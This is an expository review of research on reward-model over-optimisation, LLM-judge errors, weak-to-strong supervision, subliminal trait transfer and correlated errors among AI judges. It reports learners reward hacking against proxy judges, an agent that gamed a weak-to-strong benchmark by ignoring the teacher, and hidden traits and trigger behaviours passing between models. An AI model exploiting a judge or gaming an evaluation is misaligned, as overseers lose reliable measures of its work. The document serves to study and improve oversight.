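Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to score pairs of answers from a language model, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained the language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and treated the gold model's scores as the true quality of the language model's answers.

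The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

#### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues described the gold score with simple formulas. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the model generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score relative to the start is

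R = d(α − βd)

Here α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly the proxy's faults undo it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

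For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

#### Noise does not explain the fall

The distinction between random and systematic error helps explain this shape. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high scores then partly selects for noise that happens to be positive. If the noise and the true quality have equal variance, only half of any gain in the score is, on average, a gain in true quality. But the average true quality never falls as the score rises.

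Since the gold score did fall, something else must have been at work. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the proxy's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the language model will eventually write answers that are far too long. The gold model's labels contained no random noise, so the proxies' errors came from what they had failed to learn. (In *AlpacaFarm*, by contrast, over-optimisation appeared only when the simulated annotators were noisy.)

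#### What the design assumes about people

Gao and colleagues used a program in place of the human, so they could measure "true" quality as often as they liked during training and vary one factor at a time. But this setup relied on assumptions about people. The simulated human never contradicts itself or gets tired, and its preferences are simple enough for a neural network to represent exactly.

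*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that such studies usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a proxy to capture fully. However, the size difference imitates only this difference in complexity. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, and models built in similar ways may make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to real settings for this reason.

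They say the study's main limitation is that it also omits cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the simulation has no gap between what the labeller chooses and what the labeller intends. The curves therefore show how a learner exploits the difference between a proxy and its labels, but a learner trained on human labels can also exploit the labellers' mistakes.

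### Wrong approvals by language-model judges

Many judges are now language models that check answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a judge wrongly approves what a learner has just learned to do. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models not used in the training served as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected.

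| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Only about 10% of the weak judge's verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers were wrong approvals. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because it counts all verdicts and the table counts only new approvals. Still, a team that checked the judge before training would have greatly overestimated its reliability. On a separate medical benchmark, the learner trained with the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The learner trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

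The judges made systematic errors, marking a criterion as met when an answer satisfied only one of its two requirements, merely implied the required claim, or was on the right topic without making the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

A better judge also did not make up for an incomplete rubric. Frontier models that used the rubric preferred the answers of the learner trained with the strong judge, while frontier models without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained learner's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This is an example of the gap between labels and intentions that Gao and colleagues could not simulate. However, the evidence comes from a panel of other models. They agree with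 human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so all three models could still make the same mistakes.

### A frontier model as the scarce expert

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies the case where an expert can judge the learner's work well but has time for only a small part of it. A strong language model played the expert. A weaker model, about as strong as the learner, learned to judge as the expert did, and the learner trained on this proxy's scores.

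The experiments used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for a proposed project in AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each story or plan, then scored it out of 100.

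Ye and Benton first trained each learner directly on the expert's scores to find out how much improvement was possible. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then expressed every other result as a share of that improvement. The table also shows how many fewer expert judgements each method used than direct training.

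| How the proxy was prepared | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No training, only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Prompting with feedback from the expert | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on feedback from the expert | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

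The untrained proxy's scores already correlated with the expert's, so the learner improved at first, but within a few hundred training steps it began to over-optimise the proxy's scores. Even this method needed some expert judgements to show when the true score had begun to fall.

#### Prompting

In the main version of the prompting method, a strong model compared the expert's critiques with the proxy's and wrote a rubric to make the proxy judge more like the expert. The learner trained with this rubric until the expert's scores fell. The expert then judged some of the learner's latest work, and the strong model wrote a new rubric.

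Most of the improvement came from the first rubric. Later ones helped little, and for research plans the method did no better than the untrained proxy. Showing the proxy complete examples of the expert's grading mostly didn't help, except when each story prompt had its own examples. Ye and Benton suggest that changing the proxy's prompt does less to correct its judgement once the learner has trained against the proxy.

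These experiments used most of the expert's judgements to compare possible prompts and detect over-optimisation, and only about ten examples for each rubric. Any estimate of the expert time a method saves must therefore include time spent on checking as well as on teaching.

#### Fine-tuning on written feedback

The fine-tuning method changes the proxy itself:

1. The expert writes critiques and scores for several thousand of the original model's outputs.
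2. The proxy trains to reproduce these critiques and scores.
3. The learner trains on the proxy's scores for several hundred steps.
4. The expert judges a fresh set of the learner's outputs, the proxy trains on them, and the process returns to step 3.

For stories, the version that used the fewest judgements started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each later round, achieving about 80% of the possible improvement. The version that achieved the full improvement started with 20,000 and added 10,000 per round. Very small amounts of feedback were counterproductive, because fine-tuning at first made the proxy agree less with the expert.

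These savings are large, but the remaining work would still take people considerable time. If a human critic spent 20 minutes on each story, the first 3,000 critiques alone would take 1,000 hours.

#### Why scores alone gave a fragile proxy

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's scores without the critiques, with as much data as the largest amount used above. Each update brought the proxy's scores closer to the expert's on the learner's current stories. But the learner over-optimised against the proxy within 200 steps of each update, and the agreement fell again.

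A score contains much less information than a critique, which identifies what is wrong. If the expert gives a story 40 points, the reason might be the plot, the clichés or the ending. A proxy can often predict such scores from superficial features that correlate with them, but those features stop indicating quality once the learner produces them deliberately. In a further experiment, the proxy did as well when trained only on the expert's critiques as when trained on both critiques and scores.

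The comparison does not show that the missing information was the only cause. The proxy trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the proxy trained on scores produced a number directly. This difference may explain part of the score-trained proxy's fragility.

#### Choosing which outputs the expert sees

Ye and Benton tried to use the expert's time better by actively choosing the examples for the prompts. One rule picked the outputs on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most. Another picked those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most, which required the expert to judge the whole pool first. Neither rule made the proxy agree with the expert more than random choice did. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more from each other than the selection rules' averages did.

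This test covered only prompts, which can hold five to ten examples, so selection might still help with fine-tuning. But earlier work on reward models had similar results. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, which made the learner worse on some tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) returned to random selection because selecting by uncertainty brought no improvement.

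One possible reason is that over-optimisation makes the important errors easy to find. In the example of invented sources, a random sample of 100 original replies would probably include none with an invented source. After the assistant has learned to exploit the judge, most replies in such a sample might contain one. The judge's uncertainty would be a poor guide to these errors, because the judge is confident about the replies it overrates.

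#### Limits of the experiment

The expert was a language model, Claude Opus 4.1. Its scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, but Ye and Benton still describe it as a simplification of real experts' preferences. The same model also judged the final test, so a style of story that it overrates would count as a success. The 100% in the table therefore means that, by the expert model's standard, the learner did as well as one trained directly on that model's scores.

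Direct training made the learner's outputs repetitive if it continued for too long, and Ye and Benton chose the stopping point by hand. That choice affects the size of the possible improvement, and therefore every percentage in the table.

The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two random seeds per method. Differences between methods were mostly larger than differences between runs, so the advantage of fine-tuning over prompting is better supported than the exact percentages.

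### Refreshing the judge is DAgger applied to the judge

A judge trained only once, on the original model's outputs, has the same problem as a behaviour clone, because the learner's outputs change during training. Having the expert label the learner's latest outputs, and retraining the judge on those labels, solves this in the same way as DAgger. Here the judge is the model that trains on the expert's labels, and the learner's outputs are the situations it has to handle. Retraining reduces δ, the rate at which the judge and the expert disagree, on the outputs the learner currently produces.

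Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons from real people throughout training. They found that this improved performance and stopped the learner from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the learner behaved bizarrely in *Pong*.

Ye and Benton tested the point more directly. They took the story judges from successive rounds and trained a new learner from scratch against each one, keeping the judge fixed. All the judges agreed about equally well with the expert on the original model's stories, but after several hundred training steps, the judges from later rounds agreed with the expert better. The new learner achieved the full improvement with the judges from the second and third rounds, but not with the one from the first, which had been trained only on the original model's stories. The later judges had also been trained on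 more feedback in total, which may explain part of the difference.

A judge updated on one learner's outputs doesn't always work for another. Ibarz and colleagues saw failures when they froze a reward model and trained a new learner against it. In Ye and Benton's test, each new learner started from the same language model as the old one, so it may have found many of the same faults, which the later judges had already been trained to avoid.

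#### How often to refresh, and which labels to keep

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing. If the learner covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gold score rises by

βd log k

Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances can be summed.

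*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the experiment over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human, and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million. Refreshing greatly reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, roughly as the formula suggests, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

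The best proxies were trained on the labels from all rounds, similar to how DAgger retrains on everything collected so far. They probably did better mostly because they had more data. When Wolf and colleagues mixed labels from all rounds but kept the total number constant, the proxies were only slightly better than those trained on the latest labels alone.

They also compared ways of starting each round. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable. When training continued from the previous round's learner, a learner that had badly over-optimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so it is important to stop training in time.

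The judge's own score continues to rise, so it can't show when the reference panel's score has peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal than repeated expert checks. They had the learner write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the learner learns the rubric's requirements. In all four of their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference panel's score. With the weak judge, the judge's own score peaked only at or near the end of training.

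#### Where the comparison with DAgger breaks down

A learner rewarded by a judge has an incentive to produce outputs that the judge overrates, whereas a DAgger learner has no incentive to get into situations where its own predictions are wrong. Between refreshes of the judge, the rewarded learner moves away from the outputs the expert has labelled and towards the judge's remaining errors, so an error rate measured at the last refresh is soon too low.

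Refreshing the judge also corrects only errors that show up in the learner's outputs. If an invented source gets a high score, the learner will invent sources more often, and they will appear in the next sample. But the learner's reward doesn't affect how often a new type of fraud appears in customers' messages. If the fraud is absent from the training prompts, the expert never sees it, however often the judge is refreshed.

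## Experiments on which teacher errors a student inherits

A learner that only copies labels gets no reward for exploiting its teacher's mistakes, and it can become more accurate than the teacher. That depends largely on whether it can learn the pattern behind the teacher's errors.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used small language models in place of the people, in three steps:

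1. A small model, the teacher, trained on correct labels and then labelled new examples. It was therefore a learned stand-in.
2. A larger model, the student, trained on the teacher's labels.
3. Another copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, to show the best result the student could be expected to reach.

The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

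share recovered = (student − teacher) / (best result − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, students almost always beat their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But on the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

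The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share a mistake on at least 10%. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

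Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It relies on the student's answers being better than the labels. If the student is confidently wrong, as the classifiers trained on model labels often were in the TikTok study, the term could reinforce the error.

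### Newer attempts to close the gap

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argued for and against each answer, and a group of 7-billion-parameter teachers trained on the arguments along with the correct labels. The share recovered rose from 44.1% to 76.5% on science questions and from 35% to 70% on a set of human preferences. The preference result means little, because the teacher's accuracy was 48.8% and the best result was 50.8% on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

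Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a much larger improvement. Two researchers spent seven days refining four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student on chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days devising and testing their own methods and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

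A student can therefore escape nearly all the effects of a weak teacher's errors, at least with small models and a method suited to the task. But the Claude agents could request a score for every idea they tried, and computing that score requires correct labels. A company that has only a stand-in's labels could not search for a method this way. A student can also score well without learning to filter out its teacher's errors. On the mathematics tasks, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, which was usually right. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

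*Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on learning when to trust a weak teacher's labels, still describes a persistent gap between students trained on such labels and students trained on correct ones.

### Errors the student can reproduce

Burns and colleagues also compared teachers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. The students were simple classifiers that took as input a language model's internal representation of science questions.

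- Some teachers read only part of the same representation, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly. The student did little better than these teachers.
- For other students, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the first teachers' labels. These students became far more accurate than their labels.
- In a mixed condition, the researchers added random flips to the answers of a teacher that the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this teacher had without the flips.

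In the mixed condition, one set of labels contained both kinds of error. Training removed most of the random errors, but the student kept the teacher's own mistakes.

An extreme version of the experiment added the teacher's label to the text of every question, which made copying trivial. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The extra confidence term raised this to only about 5%.

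Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for this effect. It applies to a simple kind of student that finds the closest fit to its labels within a fixed set of patterns, with errors measured as mean squares. The teacher's error then splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot:

teacher's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + A

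Here A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student has lower error than its teacher exactly when the unrepresentable part of the teacher's error is larger than A.

Suppose a teacher's error of 5 consists of parts of 4 and 1, and A is 2. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6. The teachers are equally accurate in both cases, so a teacher's accuracy alone does not show which student will do better. Li and Cai prove that, in general, a team needs some correct labels to find out, however much unlabelled data it has.

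The formula covers only simple students, but experiments with language models give similar results. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 language tasks. Students gained less on tasks where they already made mistakes similar to the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

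On test items that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, students trained on the teacher's labels were right 71.9% of the time. They therefore avoided most of the teacher's avoidable mistakes.

A company that builds its stand-in and its new classifier from the same base model probably gives up some of this benefit.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

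One way to find a simulated expert's mistakes is to ask a second model the same questions and have a person review any disagreements. This catches only errors that the two models do not share.

Simple agreement rates hide the problem, because two accurate models agree on most items just by being right. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure of similarity called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

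The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between independence and full agreement. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer. Among 130 language models, κ was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

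*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this similarity may come from faults in the questions. If the official answer is wrong, two good models that both give the right one count as sharing an error. Such faults could not easily explain why a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

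Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts *k* judges with an average error correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

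Choosing models from different families does not solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied false agreement, in which two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have a 20% error rate and err independently, both would accept 4% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues, who read models' verdicts from their internal activations, found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. Those correlations would raise the 4% to 9.8% and 8.2%. The measured rates of false agreement were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another method of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from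 the same family. Lowering the error rates would help more than using a model from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also show that some shared errors can be detected without correct labels. If a model labels both "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72" as true, one of those labels must be wrong. If two models both do this, they share an error. But if both label only the false claim as true, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. The same would happen if two moderation models both labeled "this is harmless" as true and "this is harmful" as false for a new fraud.

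### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In the experiments so far, a person with enough time and knowledge could have found the wrong labels by reading them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a teacher can also pass on a trait through data that contain no visible sign of it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

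1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student trains on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from independently initialised ones. Their mathematical explanation assumes that both models start with the same weights. Under suitable conditions, a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's then also moves the student's other behaviour towards the teacher's.

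Later tests found that the student and teacher don't need to share starting weights, but that sharing them makes a great difference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting weights and the order of the training data in language models with 160 million parameters. It counted the runs in which the student was more likely than every comparison student to name the teacher's favourite animal. The comparison students had teachers with no favourite.

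| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model (LoRA), not when they trained all the model's weights. It mostly disappeared if the prompt changed between training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the training prompt, but only 13% with no prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of their small models, so LoRA is not essential.

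Some traits that a student inherits from its teacher might do harm in a moderation system. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the teacher was prompted to be evil, and the student saw only data on unrelated tasks. As the amount of data grew, the share of the student's answers that a language model judged unsafe rose from 2.0% to 33.7%. The student was still about as likely as before to open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so a simple refusal test would have missed the change. *Imprinting* (2026) gives an example of two students whose teachers had different attitudes to risk. The student with a harm-accepting teacher accepted a risk of injury to people, while the other chose the safer option.

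The form of the labels also matters. Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In that experiment, the student wrote the text and the teacher assessed it, much as in DAgger. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. A stand-in that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" gives the learner far less information per item, so hidden traits would presumably pass on less easily, though none of these experiments used such labels.

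### Inheritance on rare and novel cases

The results suggest three kinds of inherited error. The table shows how each is likely to affect the student on rare and novel cases, and which entries are based on experiments.

| Teacher's error | What the student learns | On rare cases | On novel cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Usually the majority answer, which is right | Few labels to average (inference) | Few errors are random if the teacher is a fixed model (inference) |
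| Systematic error | The teacher's rule, if the student can represent it | More harm if the student's data contain a different share of rare cases from the teacher's (tested on images) | The student can end up worse than its teacher (tested on images) |
| Hidden trait | A tendency that individual labels do not show | Less transfer if the behaviour needs a rare trigger (tested) | The trait may appear where nobody has checked (inference) |

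Random errors average out only with enough labels. If each label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of five labels is wrong about 16% of the time, but the majority of 50 is almost never wrong. Active learning helps by finding more examples of a rare kind.

The same selection can harm the student when the teacher's errors are systematic. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied image collections in which most objects appear against a typical background but a minority, such as a cow in a desert, do not. Teachers trained on collections with few or no minority images tended to rely on the background. Students improved on these teachers when minority images were equally scarce in their own training data, but this advantage shrank as the researchers raised the minority's share towards half.

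According to their theory, this happens because, when the teacher and student represent backgrounds very differently, the student's extra error grows with the square of the difference between the minority's share of the teacher's training data and its share of the student's. If 5% of the teacher's images were minority cases, a student trained on 50% minority cases has nine times as much of this error as one trained on 20%. Uncertainty sampling could create the same mismatch by filling half a batch with rare conversations that made up 1% of the stand-in's training data, though this is an inference because the study did not use active learning. When the teacher had trained on equal numbers of majority and minority images, raising the minority's share of the student's data helped. This suggests that it could help to give the stand-in more human-labelled rare cases before it labels the batch.

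Hidden behaviour that depends on a rare trigger seems harder to pass on. The teachers in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) refused requests almost every time a secret trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' written answers inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more. Transfer also depended on exposure to the trigger, so a selection rule that happened to favour items containing it might increase the transfer, though no experiment described here tested that.

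*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest evidence on novel cases. The teacher was an image classifier that had to label kinds of images it had not trained on. On ordinary photographs, the student recovered about 60% of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. The researchers then distorted the photographs in 19 ways and trained a separate student on each version, and 11 of these students did worse than the teacher. The student also gained little on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, scoring 46.8% to the teacher's 43.8%. A student trained on correct labels scored 94.8%, so the teacher's labels were limiting the student. Tests on text showed less damage, but the students there had more training data under the new conditions than under the familiar ones, which makes the comparison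 less certain.

These images looked unfamiliar but came from familiar categories. None of the experiments tested a teacher on a category it had never encountered, such as a new type of fraud. A stand-in would probably make a systematic error, giving most instances the label of the familiar conversations they resembled. A student pretrained on more text might recognise the fraud anyway, just as the stronger students avoided many of their teachers' mistakes. But if the wrong labels follow a simple pattern, such as "payment questions are harmless", the student can learn that pattern instead.

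## Methods that divide the labelling between a model and people

People can keep a model's mistakes out of the training data by labelling the items that the model would get wrong. Researchers can also use human labels to correct a statistic computed from the model's labels, or to estimate how reliable the model's labels are. Each use requires a different sample of items, and a sample that suits one use can be nearly useless for another.

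### Sending each item to the better labeller

Ordinary active learning assumes a single oracle that is always right, always answers and charges the same for every question. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) dropped all of these assumptions. Its learner chooses the pair of item and oracle with the highest expected utility that the budget allows. In most of the paper's tests, this worked better than relying on one imperfect oracle. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* later treated the problem as a sequence of decisions, in which the learner tracks how likely its existing labels are to be right.

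Suppose a correct label is worth $1 to the moderation company, and each label costs 1 cent from the stand-in or 50 cents from a person. On common conversations, the stand-in is right 98% of the time and a person 99%, so after costs their labels are worth an average of 97 and 49 cents. On a new type of fraud, the stand-in is right 10% of the time and a person 90%, so their labels are worth 9 and 40 cents. Comparing these values identifies the better labeller in both cases, but the company can't know the stand-in's accuracy on a type of fraud that nobody has seen before.

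#### Learning to defer

Learning to defer deals with the same choice in a system that is already in use and must either decide a case or pass it to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier *h* together with a rejector *r*, which equals 1 when the case goes to the person. The aim is to minimise the average of

(1 − r(x)) · [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · [m ≠ y]

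where y is the true label, m is the person's answer, and each square bracket counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The best possible rule defers whenever the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's. If the classifier has an 80% chance of being right and the person 75%, the classifier should keep the case, even though 80% may look doubtful. A team can use the same rule to divide a training pool between a stand-in and its annotators.

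Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier and the rejector jointly can work better than applying the rule to separately trained models, where one model classifies, a second predicts when the person is right, and their scores are compared. Suppose the person judges one large group of cases perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to fit both that group and a smaller one. A classifier trained alone fits neither group. With joint training, the rejector can send the large group to the person, so the classifier only has to fit the small one. In 200 artificial problems of this sort, joint training beat the comparison of scores by 6.4 percentage points on average.

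The gain was smaller on photographs of ten kinds of object, where a simulated person's answer for each image was drawn from those of 50 crowdworkers. Comparing scores gave a combined accuracy of 95.1%, about the same as the person's 95.2% alone, while joint training gave 96.3%. The jointly trained classifier labelled only 52% of the images itself, against 79% for the classifier used in the score comparison, and was right on 99.2% of those it labelled.

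Combining two labellers can also make errors more unequal. In an experiment on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 for the system that compared their confidence, an increase that separate audits of the classifier and the expert would not have revealed.

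Deferral methods need examples of each expert's answers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) presents a method that reduces that requirement by up to 91.3%. The method lists the labels that remain plausible for an item, then picks the expert who is best at telling them apart.

#### People change during the day

Most of this work assumes that a person's accuracy stays constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. In an image-labelling task, Mou and colleagues also found nine crowdworkers who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

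Their system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session, and also receives the results of recent cases it deferred to the expert. With the recorded answers of three crowdworkers, it raised combined accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a system that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern, since withholding the recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points in simulation. The recent results matter more when the expert departs from the usual pattern, but the system gets them only for cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no results that could show when the expert has recovered.

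### When the model's own confidence decides

When a language model does the labelling, the simplest way to decide which items need a human label is to use the model's reported confidence. Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2024), in *Enhancing Text Classification through LLM-Driven Active Learning and Human Annotation*, had GPT-3.5 give each text a label and a confidence percentage, and used a human label if the percentage fell below a threshold. The table shows the quality of the final classifiers after training on about half of each dataset, and the labelling costs, estimated from published prices.

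| Source of labels | Fake news: F1 | Cost | Film genres: F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 only | 0.904 | $8 | 0.434 | $4 |
| People if confidence is below 80% | 0.924 | $188 | 0.536 | $348 |
| People if confidence is below 90% | 0.987 | $2,157 | 0.827 | $1,354 |
| People only | 0.979 | $7,045 | 0.844 | $3,725 |

The 90% threshold did about as well as human labels at roughly a third of the cost. The 80% threshold did much worse, and the error rates on fake news show why. GPT-3.5 mislabelled 27% of these articles, but only about 4% of the articles fell below 80% confidence. Rouzegar and Makrehchi point out that low confidence was a good sign of error, and nearly half of that 4% were mislabelled. But those errors covered only about 2% of all the articles. GPT-3.5 mislabelled the other 25% with at least 80% confidence, so the threshold missed more than nine in ten errors.

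Choosing the better threshold requires correct labels, and a threshold that works on familiar items may not work on new ones. A classifier's confidence reflects how clearly an item falls on one side of its learned boundary, not whether the training data contained anything similar. For example, the company's stand-in may score fraudulent messages that resemble ordinary payment enquiries as 97% harmless. A 90% threshold would then send none of them to a person.

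Novelty detection instead measures how far an item lies from the training data, as the method of Biré and colleagues did to decide when to request help on the race track. It can flag an item even when the stand-in labels it with complete confidence. But the distance depends on which features the detector measures, so it may flag a harmless conversation in new slang and miss a new fraud written in the usual customer-service English. Novelty detection is therefore most useful when new kinds of cases differ from the training data in the features it measures.

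### Disagreement as a sign of error

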